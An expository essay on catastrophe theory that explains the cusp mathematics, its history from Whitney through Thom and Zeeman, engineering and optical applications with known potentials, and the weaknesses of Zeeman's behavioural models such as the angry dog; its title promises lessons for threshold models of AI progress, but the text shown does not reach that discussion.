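# The rise and fall of catastrophe theory, and what it warns about threshold models of AI progress

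## What catastrophe theory says and how it became famous

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that classifies the ways in which a gradual change in a cause can produce a sudden jump in an effect. The jump is called a "catastrophe", though it may be harmless. The French mathematician René Thom created the theory in the 1960s, and the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman popularized it in the 1970s with models of frightened dogs, stock market crashes, prison riots, growing embryos and nations close to war. From 1977 other mathematicians argued that many of these applications rested on little evidence, and the theory's reputation fell steeply, although its central theorem remained valid. This history matters for threshold models in general, in which crossing a critical input value changes the outcome abruptly or in kind. Some forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI)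 are models of this type.

### A disk and two rubber bands

In his April 1976 *Scientific American* article, *Catastrophe Theory*, Zeeman explained the basic ideas with a toy that readers could build at home. A cardboard disk, mounted on a board, turns on a pivot at its centre. Two rubber bands, each about as long when slack as the disk is wide, pull on a single point near the disk's edge. A pin holds the far end of one band to the board. The experimenter slowly slides the far end of the other band around on the side of the disk opposite the pin.

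For most of these movements the disk turns only a little, but at certain positions of the hand it swings abruptly from one side to the other. If the experimenter marks those positions, the marks form a diamond with inward-curving sides and four sharp corners.

The angle of the machine's disk is the state variable, the quantity that may jump. The two coordinates of the hand-held end are the control variables, the slowly changing inputs to which the state responds. The potential is the energy stored in the stretched bands, as a function of the disk's angle. Friction damps the disk's motion, so the disk comes to rest at a local minimum of this potential, where a small turn in either direction would raise the energy.

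As long as the hand stays outside the diamond, the energy graph has one trough and the disk sits in it. When the hand crosses a side of the diamond, a second trough forms. It deepens as the hand moves on and eventually becomes deeper than the first, but a hump of higher energy between the two keeps the disk where it is until the hand reaches the opposite side of the diamond. There the hump and the old trough merge and disappear, and the disk swings to the remaining trough. If the experimenter then reverses the path, the disk swings back only at the side where the hand first entered, not where it has just swung.

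The jump up and the jump down happen at different values of the control variable, an effect called hysteresis. The outline of the diamond is the bifurcation set, the values of the control variables at which a stable state appears or disappears.

### The cusp in numbers

Near the corner of the diamond closest to the disk, a suitable relabelling turns the energy of the bands into a simple formula:

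V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax − bx²/2

Here x is the state variable, and a and b are the control variables. In the machine, a corresponds roughly to the sideways position of the hand and b to its distance beyond the corner. The system can be in equilibrium only where the graph of V is level, so where its slope is zero:

x³ − bx − a = 0

A cubic equation like this one has either one real solution or three. When there are three, the outer two are minima of V and therefore stable states, while the middle one is a maximum, on which no system can stay. The change from one solution to three happens where two solutions coincide, and there the second derivative, 3x² − b, is zero as well. Putting b = 3x² into the equilibrium equation gives a = −2x³. Both 4b³ and 27a² then equal 108x⁶, and so the bifurcation set is the curve

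4b³ = 27a²

Plotted with a and b as axes, this curve has two branches that meet at the origin in a sharp point called a cusp, which gives the whole form its name. There are two stable states between the branches and only one outside them.

Suppose that b stays at 3 while a slowly changes. The equilibria are then as follows.

| a | lower stable state | unstable state | upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
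| −3 | −2.10 | none | none |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 (vanishing) |
| −1 | −1.88 | 0.35 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| 2 | −1 (vanishing) | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | none | none | 2.10 |

A system that starts at a = −3 has only the lower state available. As a increases, the state rises gradually from −2.10 to −1. At a = 2 the lower state meets the unstable one, both vanish, and the system jumps from −1 to 2. If a then decreases, the system stays in the upper state past a = 2 and a = 0, declining gradually to 1. At a = −2 the upper state vanishes and the system drops from 1 to −2.

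Each of these jumps, on its own, is a fold, the simplest catastrophe, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish as a single control variable changes. The fold's standard potential, x³/3 − ax, has only one minimum, at x = √a, when a is positive, and none when a is negative. Someone who knows only that a fold lies ahead can therefore predict that the present state will end, but not what will replace it. The formula for the cusp does include the second stable state.

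Zeeman called the control variable a the normal factor, because it pushes the system towards one state or the other, and b the splitting factor, because it sets how far apart the two stable states lie. Jumps occur at a = ±2(b/3)^(3/2), so raising b from 3 to 12 moves them from ±2 to ±16. When b is zero or negative, each value of a has only one stable state, so there are no jumps. A system can therefore move smoothly from the lower state to the upper one if b falls below zero, a rises, and b then increases again. Zeeman's example is a liquid that turns into a gas without boiling because its temperature and pressure follow a path around the critical point.

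### Five signs, and two rules for when to jump

Zeeman listed five signs of a cusp, four of which appear in the table. Bimodality means that two distinct outcomes are common under the same conditions and intermediate ones are rare. Here, there are two stable states for every a between −2 and 2. Sudden jumps occur at either end of that range. Hysteresis means that the upward and downward jumps happen at different values of a, in this case four units apart. Inaccessibility means that the system never rests in a certain band of states, which for b = 3 runs from −1 to 1 whatever the value of a.

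Divergence, the remaining sign, shows up only when b changes too. If two systems have a fixed at 0.01 and −0.01, and both start at b = −3, their states differ by less than 0.01 at first. As b rises to 3 in both, their states move apart without jumping, to about 1.73 and −1.73.

Zeeman advised anyone who noticed one of the five signs to look for the other four, and he called a process that showed more than one a "candidate" for description as a cusp. The word was apt because inferring a cusp from one or two signs needs further evidence. A cusp implies all five signs if the system stays in a trough until the trough vanishes, but other mechanisms can also produce a split in outcomes or a sudden change.

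Even the inference from the cusp to the signs depends on that rule about jumping. The table uses the delay rule, under which the system stays in its minimum until that minimum vanishes, as the rubber-band machine does. With b = 3 and a = 1, for instance, the lower state has an energy of about −0.61 and the upper state one of about −4.06, but the hump between them is at 0.17, and the system stays in the shallower trough. Under the Maxwell rule, named after the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, the system always moves to the deepest minimum. With b still at 3, the two minima are equally deep at a = 0, so the system jumps there from −1.73 to 1.73 when a is rising and back again at the same point when a is falling, without hysteresis.

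Zeeman rewrote van der Waals's equation for liquids and gases as a cusp, with temperature and pressure as control variables and density as the state variable. Water can follow either the Maxwell rule or the delay rule. It ordinarily boils and condenses at the same temperature and pressure, as under the Maxwell rule. But a careful experimenter can heat the liquid well past its normal boiling point, or cool the vapour below its normal condensation point, and the delay rule then describes the water better. Physicists used overheated liquids in bubble chambers and overcooled vapours in cloud chambers to detect subatomic particles.

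Which rule holds thus depends on the system and its disturbances, and can't be determined from the shape of the potential alone. Similarly, the economist J. Barkley Rosser writes in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (2003) that when an economic model has several equilibria, the modeller must add assumptions about how the system moves between them. A forecast of when a jump will come depends heavily on these assumptions. In the worked example, they move the predicted jump from a = 0 to a = 2.

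### Thom's classification theorem

Many formulas besides x⁴/4 − ax − bx²/2 have minima that appear and disappear. Thom showed that, under certain conditions, they all reduce to a short list of standard forms. *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market* (Robbin, 2013) states the result exactly for two control variables. Near any equilibrium, a generic potential is equivalent to one of three forms: an ordinary equilibrium where nothing jumps, a fold, or a cusp. With up to four control variables, the list of catastrophes has seven entries: the fold, which needs one control variable; the cusp, which needs two; the swallowtail, the hyperbolic umbilic and the elliptic umbilic, which need three; and the butterfly and the parabolic umbilic, which need four. Rosser credits the rigorous proofs to Bernard Malgrange and John Mather.

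The result looked so powerful because it allows any finite number of state variables, even billions. Near a catastrophe, all but one or two of them enter the potential only as squared terms, which do not affect the jump. Zeeman concluded that a model with a single behaviour variable might stand in for the states of billions of neurons in the brain, all varying at once. This appealed to sciences that had more variables than they could ever measure.

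It came with conditions, and much of the later quarrel was over whether the applications met them.

The theory requires a potential, which is a smooth function whose minimum (or, with the signs reversed, maximum) the system settles into. Many systems do not settle this way. Zeeman himself gave the example of a bowed violin string, which repeats a cycle of positions and never comes to rest. He also acknowledged that the brain's alpha rhythm, a regular electrical wave, is a cycle, and that nobody yet had the rules for jumps between cycles.

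The list of types applies when there are at most four control variables. According to Rosser, it grows to eleven types with five variables and becomes infinite with more than five.

The family of potentials has to be generic, meaning that its form survives small changes to the functions involved. Robbin's slides give an example of a family that is not generic, in which b is held at exactly zero in the cusp potential and only a varies. If b is slightly above zero, there are two folds close together, and if it is slightly below, there are none, so even a tiny change in b alters the family's form. Mathematicians ignore such exceptions because every potential has generic ones arbitrarily close to it. A modeller may still have to worry about them, because a real system can have a symmetry or obey a law that keeps it exactly at the exceptional value.

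The result is local, meaning that it describes the potential only in some neighbourhood of one equilibrium. It does not determine how large that neighbourhood is or what other minima lie outside it.

Finally, it holds only up to smooth changes of coordinates. In Robbin's statement, a potential W with control variables c and state variables v is equivalent to another, W′, if there are smooth relabellings c′ = γ(c) and v′ = φ(c, v) and a function κ of the control variables alone such that

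W′(c′, v′) = W(c, v) + κ(c)

Adding κ(c) raises or lowers the whole energy graph without moving any minimum, but the relabellings may stretch and bend every axis. A cusp remains a cusp and two stable states remain two, but the numerical values can change. In the worked example, the system jumps from −1 to 2 at a = 2. In a real system equivalent to the example, the jump may be of any size and occur at any value of the real control variable. To find those values, one has to measure the system or derive its potential from known laws.

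The freedom to relabel has an advantage, as the rubber-band machine shows. Robbin gives no exact formula for the energy of the elastics, which depends on the rubber, and doesn't need one. Two candidate formulas are equivalent, and give the same qualitative picture, if one can be gradually blended into the other while the potential stays generic throughout. This argument relies on knowing beforehand that the bands store energy and that the disk settles at a minimum of that energy, which nobody doubts for a piece of cardboard.

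The theorem sets an upper limit on complexity, but it was easy to read more into it. Zeeman stated the limit correctly when he wrote that with two causes the cusp is the most complicated thing that can happen to the graph. A fold is also possible, or no catastrophe at all. But in his next sentence he concluded that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, "the process must be described by a catastrophe". He left out the conditions he had given a few lines earlier, that there must be a function to be minimised or maximised and no more than four controlling factors. A reader who remembered only that conclusion could believe that seeing a jump was enough to justify drawing a cusp.

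### From Whitney to *Scientific American*

Nearly all the applications used two catastrophes, the fold and the cusp, that are older than the theory. In 1955 the American mathematician Hassler Whitney studied smooth maps from one surface to another and proved that folds and cusps are the only kinds of singular point that survive small changes to the map. The equilibria of the cusp potential form a pleated surface above the plane of a and b, and projecting that surface straight down onto the plane gives a map of the kind Whitney studied. The edges of the pleat are folds, and the point where the pleat ends is a cusp. Rosser thinks one could call Whitney the theory's real inventor.

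Thom built on this work. He had won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in 1958 for results in topology, the study of properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. In *To Predict is not to Explain* (Thom, 2010), a book of interviews first published in French in 1991, he describes what followed as a period of depression. His field was turning into a kind of algebra he disliked and could no longer follow, so he looked for something more concrete. At the University of Strasbourg he borrowed a spherical mirror and a prism from a physicist and studied caustics, bright curves like those that reflected light makes in a cup of coffee. He watched them change shape as he moved the apparatus. He had not expected some of the shapes, and he took two or three years to understand them.

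Thom then moved from optics to biology. The embryologist C. H. Waddington was bringing together experts from several fields at the Serbelloni conferences, a series of small meetings intended to produce a theoretical biology. Thom developed the theory in this setting, according to Deakin (2006) in *History of Mathematics*. His subject was morphogenesis, the process by which an unformed mass of cells becomes an embryo with distinct parts. He wrote his book, *Stabilité structurelle et morphogenèse*, in 1967 and 1968, but it did not come out until 1972. The manuscript circulated in the meantime, and its most enthusiastic reader was Zeeman, who taught at the University of Warwick and coined the name "catastrophe theory". Zeeman's paper on the rubber-band machine also came out in 1972, in the fourth volume of Waddington's proceedings.

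After that the theory spread fast. Zeeman presented his models at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Vancouver in 1974, and Thom remembered a media storm. By December of that year the mathematician John Casti, at a research institute in Austria, had applied the theory to collapsing stars in *Catastrophe Theory and the Problem of Stellar Collapse* (1974). *Newsweek* explained the theory to its readers. Jean-Luc Godard made a film about Thom in 1976, and Salvador Dalí later took up Thom's ideas in his last paintings (Solving for Pattern, *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors*, 2014). Zeeman's favourites among his own applications include buckling, capsizing, evolution, ideologies, committee behaviour and drama (quoted in MacTutor's *Erik Christopher Zeeman*).

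Publicity for catastrophe theory repeatedly compared it to calculus. Zeeman opened his 1976 article with Newton's calculus, which scientists had used for 300 years to describe smooth change, and offered catastrophe theory as a possible language for the "inexact" sciences, where change is often abrupt. The announcement of his spring 1977 lecture at Northwestern University went further, quoting a description of the theory as the most important development in mathematics since the invention of calculus. Stephen Smale repeated the line in his review of Zeeman's collected papers, Smale (1978), and Today in Science History's *Catastrophe Theory Quotes* reproduces it from that review.

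The two founders wanted different things from the theory. Thom held that the softer sciences had gone wrong by imitating physics, and that their aim should be, in Deakin's words, "not so much to measure as to classify". He followed structuralism, the approach that linguists and anthropologists had used to describe languages and kinship systems by the relations among their parts. A good theory in this sense reduces arbitrariness and describes forms economically, but it need not predict anything. Thom said Zeeman's dog model was fundamentally qualitative and had never been meant to measure a dog's hostility.

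Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, objected that such a programme was not science, probably at the last of the Serbelloni meetings. Thom had argued that explaining the growth of form by the genetic code was like claiming to understand an unknown language because one had deciphered its alphabet. Crick concluded that Thom did not understand how science worked. Deakin, who knew and admired Thom, sides with Crick on the genetic code, since genes can switch one another on and off, much as a computer program can contain conditional instructions. But he still thinks Thom may be right about the larger question, because biology and the social sciences have too many interacting variables for simple and accurate predictive models.

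Zeeman wanted models of almost anything that experiments could test. In Thom's original conception, the control variables were the coordinates of space and time. Zeeman let them be any influence on a system, such as fear in a dog or the cost of a war to a government. Thom called this the more audacious idea. Space and time together have four dimensions, so a theory of forms in space and time automatically meets the limit of four control variables. A modeller who uses rage and fear instead has to show that a dog's behaviour depends on only those two variables, and that it settles at the minimum or maximum of some function. Zeeman knew that the evidence for most of his models was still to come. He looked forward to a decade of experiments, and added, "Only then can we judge the true worth of the method."

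## Buckling columns and light caustics: cases where the potential was known

Some applications of catastrophe theory in mechanics and optics did not have to wait for Zeeman's decade of experiments, because physicists could already write down the potential from established laws. Two examples are a column that buckles under a load and the bright lines that sunlight forms after passing through wavy glass. In both cases, most of the result came from the physics, and Thom's theorem added less than one might expect.

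### A column that leans slightly

A rigid column of length L stands on a hinge. A spring of stiffness k connects the top to a support at one side and always acts horizontally, while a load P presses straight down on the top. A small construction error makes the column lean by an angle whose sine is s when the spring is slack.

Let θ be the column's angle from the vertical. Its top is then L sin θ to one side, so the spring has stretched by L(sin θ − s), and the load sits at a height of L cos θ. The energy of the spring and the load together is

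V(θ) = ½kL²(sin θ − s)² + PL cos θ

In this potential, the angle θ is the state variable, and P and s are the control variables. The spring term comes from Hooke's law and the load term from gravity. An engineer can measure k, L and s with a ruler and a few weights.

The column is in equilibrium where the slope of V is zero:

kL²(sin θ − s) cos θ − PL sin θ = 0

Solving for P gives the load that balances the column at each angle:

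P = kL cos θ (1 − s/sin θ)

A perfectly straight column (s = 0) can also stand upright under any load, but this position is stable only while P is below kL, the critical load. A leaning column behaves differently. As it tilts further, the balancing load rises from zero, reaches a peak and then declines. The slope of P with respect to θ is kL(s/sin²θ − sin θ), which is zero when sin³θ = s. At that angle sin θ is s^(1/3) and cos θ is (1 − s^(2/3))^(1/2), so the greatest load the column can carry is

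P_max = kL(1 − s^(2/3))^(3/2)

The peak is a fold, so the slightest extra load brings the column down.

| s | initial lean | lean at collapse | greatest load, as a share of kL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.06° | 5.7° | 98.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.57° | 12.4° | 93.1% |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 27.7° | 69.5% |

A lean of 0.06°, too small to see, reduces the column's strength by about 1.5%, and a lean of about half a degree reduces it by 7%. An online engineering textbook, LibreTexts' *Structural stability of discrete conservative systems*, works through a pair of hinged bars with the same energy formula, and likewise finds that an initial angle of 0.1 radians reduces the strength by 30%. Even making the column ten times straighter removes less than four fifths of the loss, because the loss shrinks roughly as the two-thirds power of s.

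### Where the two-thirds power comes from

Write p for P/(kL), the load as a share of the critical load. For small angles and loads near critical, the energy of the column, divided by kL² and without its constant term, is approximately

−θ⁴/8 + (1 − p)θ²/2 − sθ

Setting the slope to zero gives the cubic equation of the cusp, x³ − bx − a = 0, with x = θ, b = 2(1 − p) and a = −2s. The bifurcation set 4b³ = 27a² then becomes

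1 − p = (3/2)s^(2/3)

So the two-thirds power in the column's strength comes from the shape of the cusp when load is plotted against lean. Like the theorem, the formula is local, so it is less accurate farther from the cusp point. It predicts a loss of 7.0% at s = 0.01, where the exact figure is 6.9%, and 32% at s = 0.1, where the exact figure is 30.5%.

The minus sign before θ⁴ turns the energy graph of the standard cusp upside down, so minima become maxima. Between the two branches of the curve, the column has one stable state with an unstable state on either side, and outside them it has no stable state. This "dual" cusp therefore produces a sudden jump without bimodality or hysteresis, and the column falls until something outside the model stops it.

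A small change in the design can reverse the sign of the fourth-power term. *Some Global Equilibrium Surfaces* (Sewell, 1977) compares two rigid columns, each held up by a pair of springs. In one, the springs were attached to fixed points on the column's arms and moved closer together as it tilted, and the term was negative, as above. In the other, sliders kept the springs a constant distance apart, and the term was positive. That column can tilt to 10° and carry about 5% more than its critical load, and a small flaw does it no serious harm. Both columns have a cusp with the same two-thirds power, so an engineer needs the mechanics to tell whether the cusp is dangerous.

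Among real structures, ordinary slender columns and flat plates behave like the safe design, while thin cylindrical shells compressed along their axis, such as the walls of a rocket, behave like the dangerous one.

### Koiter's law, and what catastrophe theory added to it

Engineers had this law before catastrophe theory existed. The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter derived it in his doctoral thesis at Delft in 1945, starting from the theory of elasticity. In its English translation, Koiter (1970), in *The Stability of Elastic Equilibrium*, reduces the energy of a structure near its critical load to three terms. One is proportional to the size of the flaw and to the amount of buckling, another to the square of the buckling and the distance from the critical load, and the last to the nth power of the buckling. If the structure is of the dangerous sort, the flaw lowers the buckling load by an amount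 proportional to

(size of flaw)^((n − 2)/(n − 1))

For a structure that buckles equally easily to either side, n is normally 4 and the exponent is two thirds. If it buckles more easily to one side, n is normally 3 and the exponent is one half, so a small flaw lowers the buckling load even more.

This explained why thin shells had long been collapsing in laboratories at as little as a quarter of the calculated load. An earlier explanation by the engineer L. H. Donnell relied on dents so large that experimenters would have noticed them. Koiter needed dents only about a tenth as deep for the one form he calculated in detail. The law also explained why results varied widely from one test to the next, because near s = 0 a tiny difference between two specimens makes a large difference to their strength.

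The best direct test used a simple frame of two bars. *Postbuckling Theory*, a 1970 review by Hutchinson and Koiter, reports that J. Roorda loaded the frame slightly off-centre by varying amounts, and that the measured buckling loads matched the calculated ones remarkably well. The evidence for shells was less direct. Cylinders under outside pressure fell furthest short of their critical load at the proportions where the theory predicted the greatest sensitivity, but nobody had measured their dents beforehand. Cylinders compressed along their axis are harder still to analyse, because many buckling patterns become possible at the same load and a single state variable is no longer enough. Flaws in shells are still a practical problem, and Hutchinson and Thompson (2018) discuss NASA's "knockdown factor", by which designers reduce a shell's calculated strength to allow for them.

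Koiter anticipated part of the idea of a generic form. He pointed out that a perfect structure is the special case in which the flaw is zero, so the general problem is the sudden snap of a flawed structure rather than the branching of a perfect one.

Catastrophe theory mainly added an assurance that the analysis was complete. An engineer who has studied a lean may wonder whether some other flaw, such as an off-centre load, would change the result. Thom's theorem implies that, near the critical load, any small smooth change to a fourth-power potential with one state variable only shifts the system to a different point on the same cusp. Sewell put the load off-centre on his dangerous column instead of tilting it, and for small flaws he got the same law, including the factor of 3/2. The theory also made it easier to see that arches, shells and boiling liquids share one geometry.

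That is useful, but much less than a new science of sudden change. Sewell noted that he had not used any results of catastrophe theory as such, and that he had introduced the flaw ad hoc, hoping the potential would turn out to be generic. He also warned against letting such simple models "acquire a life of their own" before the modeller turns to the equations of the real structure.

### How light supplies its own potential

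Catastrophe theory contributed more to the understanding of caustics, the bright curves that Thom had studied in Strasbourg. A caustic is a line or surface that a whole family of light rays touches. The physicist Michael Berry's survey *The singularities of light* includes examples such as rainbows, the bright network on the floor of a swimming pool and the bright edges around the shadows of floating insects.

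The function to classify comes from Fermat's seventeenth-century principle that light travels between two points along a path, usually the quickest, whose travel time is stationary, meaning that a slight change of path leaves the time unchanged to first order. For sunlight passing through a wavy pane of glass, the function is V(c, v), the travel time from the Sun through a point v on the glass to a point c on the far side. A ray reaches c from v only if the slope of V with respect to v is zero, so v is the state variable and the coordinates of c are the control variables. On the caustic, two rays merge and the second derivative is also zero, so the caustic is the bifurcation set.

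Robbin gives an example that needs no glass. If a wave of light starts inwards from an ellipse with half-axes A and B, V is simply the distance from a point on the ellipse to the point (x, y), and the caustic turns out to be the curve

(Ax)^(2/3) + (By)^(2/3) = (A² − B²)^(2/3)

This is a diamond with four cusps, like the one for the rubber-band machine. The column's breaking load follows a curve of the same form, since its formula can also be written as p^(2/3) + s^(2/3) = 1. When A equals B, the ellipse is a circle and the diamond shrinks to a single point, a perfect focus. A perfect focus isn't generic, because the slightest flattening of the circle opens it into four cusps. Lens makers work hard to stay close to a perfect focus, while bathroom windows and water drops, which nobody has shaped to focus light, produce the generic forms.

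Two difficulties of the general theory disappear here. The control variables are positions in space, as in Thom's original conception, so there are never more than three of them in a fixed scene. There is also no need to choose between the delay rule and the Maxwell rule, because light takes every stationary path at once rather than settling into one minimum. As the point c crosses a cusp-shaped caustic from outside to inside, the number of rays reaching it rises from one to three.

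### Berry's diffraction catastrophes

If light consisted only of rays, it would be infinitely bright on a caustic. In fact it is a wave, and diffraction blurs the bright line into a pattern of fringes. To calculate the pattern, a physicist adds up the contributions from every v, each with a phase that depends on V. If V now stands for the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, and λ is the wavelength, the strength of the wave at c is proportional to

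λ^(−1/2) ∫ exp(2πiV(c, v)/λ) dv

George Airy studied the pattern for the fold in 1838, and T. Pearcey studied the one for the cusp in 1946. In *Catastrophes and Waves* (1990), Berry recalled how he came to see these as the first in a series. At the University of Bristol, he already suspected that the form of a caustic governed the fringes around it, but had only vague ideas about how to express this. He found Thom's book "mysterious", but an unpublished explanation by Zeeman helped him understand it. This led to a 1976 paper that used Thom's list to construct a standard wave pattern, a "diffraction catastrophe", for each type of caustic.

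These standard patterns also give quantitative predictions, even though the theorem specifies them only up to a change of coordinates. In optics V is known, so a physicist can calculate that change and stretch the standard pattern to fit the actual caustic. Berry reported that the stretched patterns are quantitatively accurate both near the caustic and far from it.

A change of units gives the scaling laws for these patterns. For the fold, V is v³/3 − av. Putting v = λ^(1/3)t turns V/λ into t³/3 − (a/λ^(2/3))t. The wavelength therefore affects the pattern's shape only through a/λ^(2/3), so the fringe width grows as λ^(2/3). The same substitution in the integral shows that the brightness on the caustic grows as λ^(−1/3). For the cusp, substituting v = λ^(1/4)t gives a brightness proportional to λ^(−1/2) and fringes that grow as λ^(3/4) in the direction of a and λ^(1/2) in the direction of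 b. Halving the wavelength should therefore make the light 26% brighter at a fold and 41% brighter at the point of a cusp.

White light mixes many wavelengths, each of which forms a pattern at its own scale, so the colours of the fringes depend on how the patterns overlap. In 1996 Berry and Klein calculated these colours for the fold and the cusp and found good agreement with the fringes that irregular bathroom-window glass produced. They also explained fine lines near the cusp that do not appear in the pattern of any single wavelength.

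Water drops provided a test in which the potential was calculated separately. In *The Catastrophe Optics of Liquid Drop Lenses*, Nye (1986) used surface tension and gravity to calculate the shape of a drop on a glass slide, then used that shape to predict its caustics. He assumed shallow slopes and rays nearly parallel to the axis. The calculation fully accounted for what he saw through thin drops and, to his surprise, also worked for strongly curved ones. As he expected, it failed for strongly curved drops hanging from the underside of the slide, where gravity and the steep angles have opposing effects. Some of these drops produced forms more complicated than any of Thom's seven, from the longer classification that the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold later developed.

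The same geometry holds for matter. Berry first applied his ideas to atoms scattering from solid surfaces, and *Gravitational caustics in an atom laser* (2021) reported direct images of fold and cusp caustics in a beam of falling atoms.

Berry already had a working application when the theory came under attack. Berry (1977), *In support of catastrophe theory*, was one of several letters that readers wrote to *Nature* during that year's dispute. His own work was strong evidence for the theory, though it supported a narrower claim than the publicity had made. It showed that the theory could produce new and accurate results where a physical law supplied the function.

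The critics had little reason to object to cases like these, because nobody had chosen Hooke's law or Fermat's principle to obtain a cusp, and the coefficients could be measured. If a column with s = 0.01 collapsed at 80% of its critical load instead of 93%, the engineer would know that the model or a measurement was wrong. A modeller who starts with the cusp and then looks for variables to put on its axes has no such check. Robbin quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has the advantages of "theft over honest toil" after assuming a convenient formula for the energy of the rubber-band machine.

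Zeeman, however, placed his greatest hopes in biology and the social sciences, where researchers seldom had a known law from which to derive a potential.

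## A dog, a war and an eating disorder: models inferred from two-way splits in behaviour

In his models of behaviour, Zeeman started from a split in what animals or people do and inferred the cusp from it, the reverse of how an engineer analyses a column. His best-known example is a dog that is both angry and afraid.

### The angry, frightened dog

Zeeman started from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's view that rage and fear pull a dog's aggression in opposite directions and that both show in its face. The dog opens its mouth wider or shows more of its teeth as its rage grows, and flattens its ears as its fear grows. In Zeeman's model, rage and fear are the control variables, and the state variable is the dog's behaviour, on a scale from retreat through cowering, avoidance, neutrality, growling and snarling to attack.

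Zeeman used a likelihood function instead of a potential. It is a graph of how likely each behaviour is for a given mixture of rage and fear, and its peaks replace the energy minima of the rubber-band machine. A calm dog's graph has one peak, at neutrality. Rage alone moves the peak to attack, and fear alone moves it to flight. When the dog feels both, the graph has peaks at attack and flight, and neutrality is the least likely response.

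Zeeman wrote that "we can deduce the shape of the entire surface", meaning the pleated surface of the cusp, from the fact that behaviour is sometimes bimodal. The predictions follow from the delay rule. An attacking dog that grows more afraid keeps attacking with little change until the attack peak vanishes, and then it suddenly flees. A cowering dog that grows steadily angrier keeps cowering and then suddenly attacks. The same mixture of rage and fear can therefore go with attack or retreat, depending on which emotion came first. If both grow together in a calm dog, a slight difference between them decides the outcome.

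Zeeman called this a "phenomenological" model, which "cannot yet be said to explain the behavior". He asked why a dog should stay at one peak until that peak vanishes, instead of passing gradually to the other. He hypothesised that moods are stable states of networks of neurons, probably in the limbic system, a part of the brain involved in emotion. He had no measurements of such networks. If his sweeping claim that an abrupt effect "must be described by a catastrophe" were true, the hypothesis would be unnecessary.

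### What two peaks leave open

Inferring a cusp from two peaks requires several assumptions, the first being that a likelihood function can be treated as a potential. A likelihood function records how often a dog does something, whereas a potential describes a force that keeps the dog doing it. Suppose a dog that is equally angry and afraid attacks in 60% of encounters and flees in 40%. It might choose at random each time, regardless of its earlier mood. The graph would then have two peaks, but the dog's behaviour would show no hysteresis.

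The number of peaks can also depend on the scale used to score behaviour. Suppose one observer's scores for a dog follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. A second observer converts each score x into 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which lies between 0 and 1. The same encounters now form two peaks, near 0.02 and 0.98, each almost twice as high as the middle. Rescaling the state variable in this way preserves the minima of an energy function, but it can change the number of peaks in a likelihood function. Nobody knows how far apart cowering and growling should be on the scale, so neither observer's scale can be called the right one.

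Rosser reports the suggestion that a modeller may not need a strict potential, only a stable Lyapunov function, which is a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles. But he adds that modellers generally can't show that such a function exists if their model is purely qualitative, as the dog model is.

The next assumption concerns the number of variables. Some readers objected that aggression is too complex for a single axis. The mathematician Ian Stewart (1983) had a good answer in *Catastrophe Theory: State of the Art and Potential Applications*, a volume of papers edited by Johnson and Lacher. One axis is enough near a cusp, however many variables describe the aggression, provided that only two control variables are effectively at work. Stewart thought the real difficulty was meeting that condition. A physicist looking for Ohm's law can purify copper, draw it into a uniform wire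 and keep its temperature constant, but nobody has found a comparable way to control the other influences on a dog's behaviour.

A third influence could produce the two peaks by itself. If half the dogs in a sample are bold and half are timid, equal rage and fear will make the first half attack and the second half flee, though no single dog has two stable states. According to a commentary printed after Stewart's paper, a researcher who finds different outcomes at the same control values can look for a further variable, or can suppose that the system maximizes some function with several peaks. Stewart distrusted the first course because social scientists already have too many variables, and because physicists would have missed many of their theories if they had explained away every multiple state. That is a reasonable argument for trying the cusp, but a researcher can find out whether dogs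 differ in boldness by testing each dog repeatedly.

Finally, the modeller has to decide how to place the rage and fear axes relative to the cusp. Zeeman placed them on opposite sides of it, so the normal factor a depends on the difference between rage (R) and fear (F), and the splitting factor b depends on their sum. For example, let a = 2(R − F) and b = R + F − 5, and suppose an observer scores fear at a constant 4 while rage rises from 0. In the cusp equation x³ − bx − a = 0, the dog's state x rises gradually from −1.83 to −1.35. When R reaches about 6.4, x jumps to 2.69, and this jump represents the dog's switch to attacking.

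Now let rage be only the splitting factor and fear only the normal factor, with b = R − 1 and a = 3 − F. With fear at 4, b takes the same values as before, but a stays at −1. As rage rises to 6.4, the state falls smoothly from −0.68 to −2.42, so the dog retreats more firmly as it gets angrier and never attacks.

These two models are equivalent under the theorem, because it allows smooth relabelling of the control variables. Zeeman had a reason to prefer the first, but it came from watching dogs, which attack when they feel only rage and flee when they feel only fear. The theorem didn't give him the direction of the axes, the potential, or the choice of rage and fear as the control variables. Stewart conceded that it also doesn't describe every type of discontinuous relationship, but he valued it as a guide to which nonlinear shapes a modeller should try first.

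### A steep curve that looks like a jump

A smooth curve can imitate much of what Zeeman described. Let x be fear's share of the dog's total emotion, from 0 for pure rage to 1 for pure fear, and let y be how strongly the dog retreats, from 0% for a full attack to 100% for full flight. Suppose that

y = 1/(1 + e^(−100(x − 0.5)))

Between x = 0.45 and x = 0.55, y rises from 0.7% to 99.3%. Each value of x has only one value of y, so there is no second stable state and no hysteresis.

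An observer could still see two peaks. Fear is hard to read precisely from a dog's ears, so suppose a recorded x of 0.5 can stand for any true value from 0.4 to 0.6, all equally likely. The response lies between 10% and 90% only if the true x is within 0.022 of 0.5, which happens in 22% of these encounters. In 39% the dog is close to a full attack, and in 39% it is close to full flight. The record then shows three of Zeeman's five signs: bimodality, a sudden change and a thinly populated middle.

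To tell the two models apart, an experimenter would keep a dog's rage constant, slowly raise its fear until it flees, and then slowly lower the fear until it attacks again. On the smooth curve, the dog passes the halfway point at x = 0.5 in both directions. In a cusp with the delay rule, the dog flees at a higher x than the x at which it attacks again. Slow reactions would also produce a gap between these two points, so the experimenter has to repeat the test while changing the fear more slowly. A gap due to slow reactions shrinks towards zero, while one due to hysteresis remains.

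Another test is to hold x at 0.5 and briefly frighten the dog. If the dog has two stable states, the fright can permanently switch it from attack to flight, whereas if its behaviour follows the smooth curve, it soon returns to its earlier behaviour.

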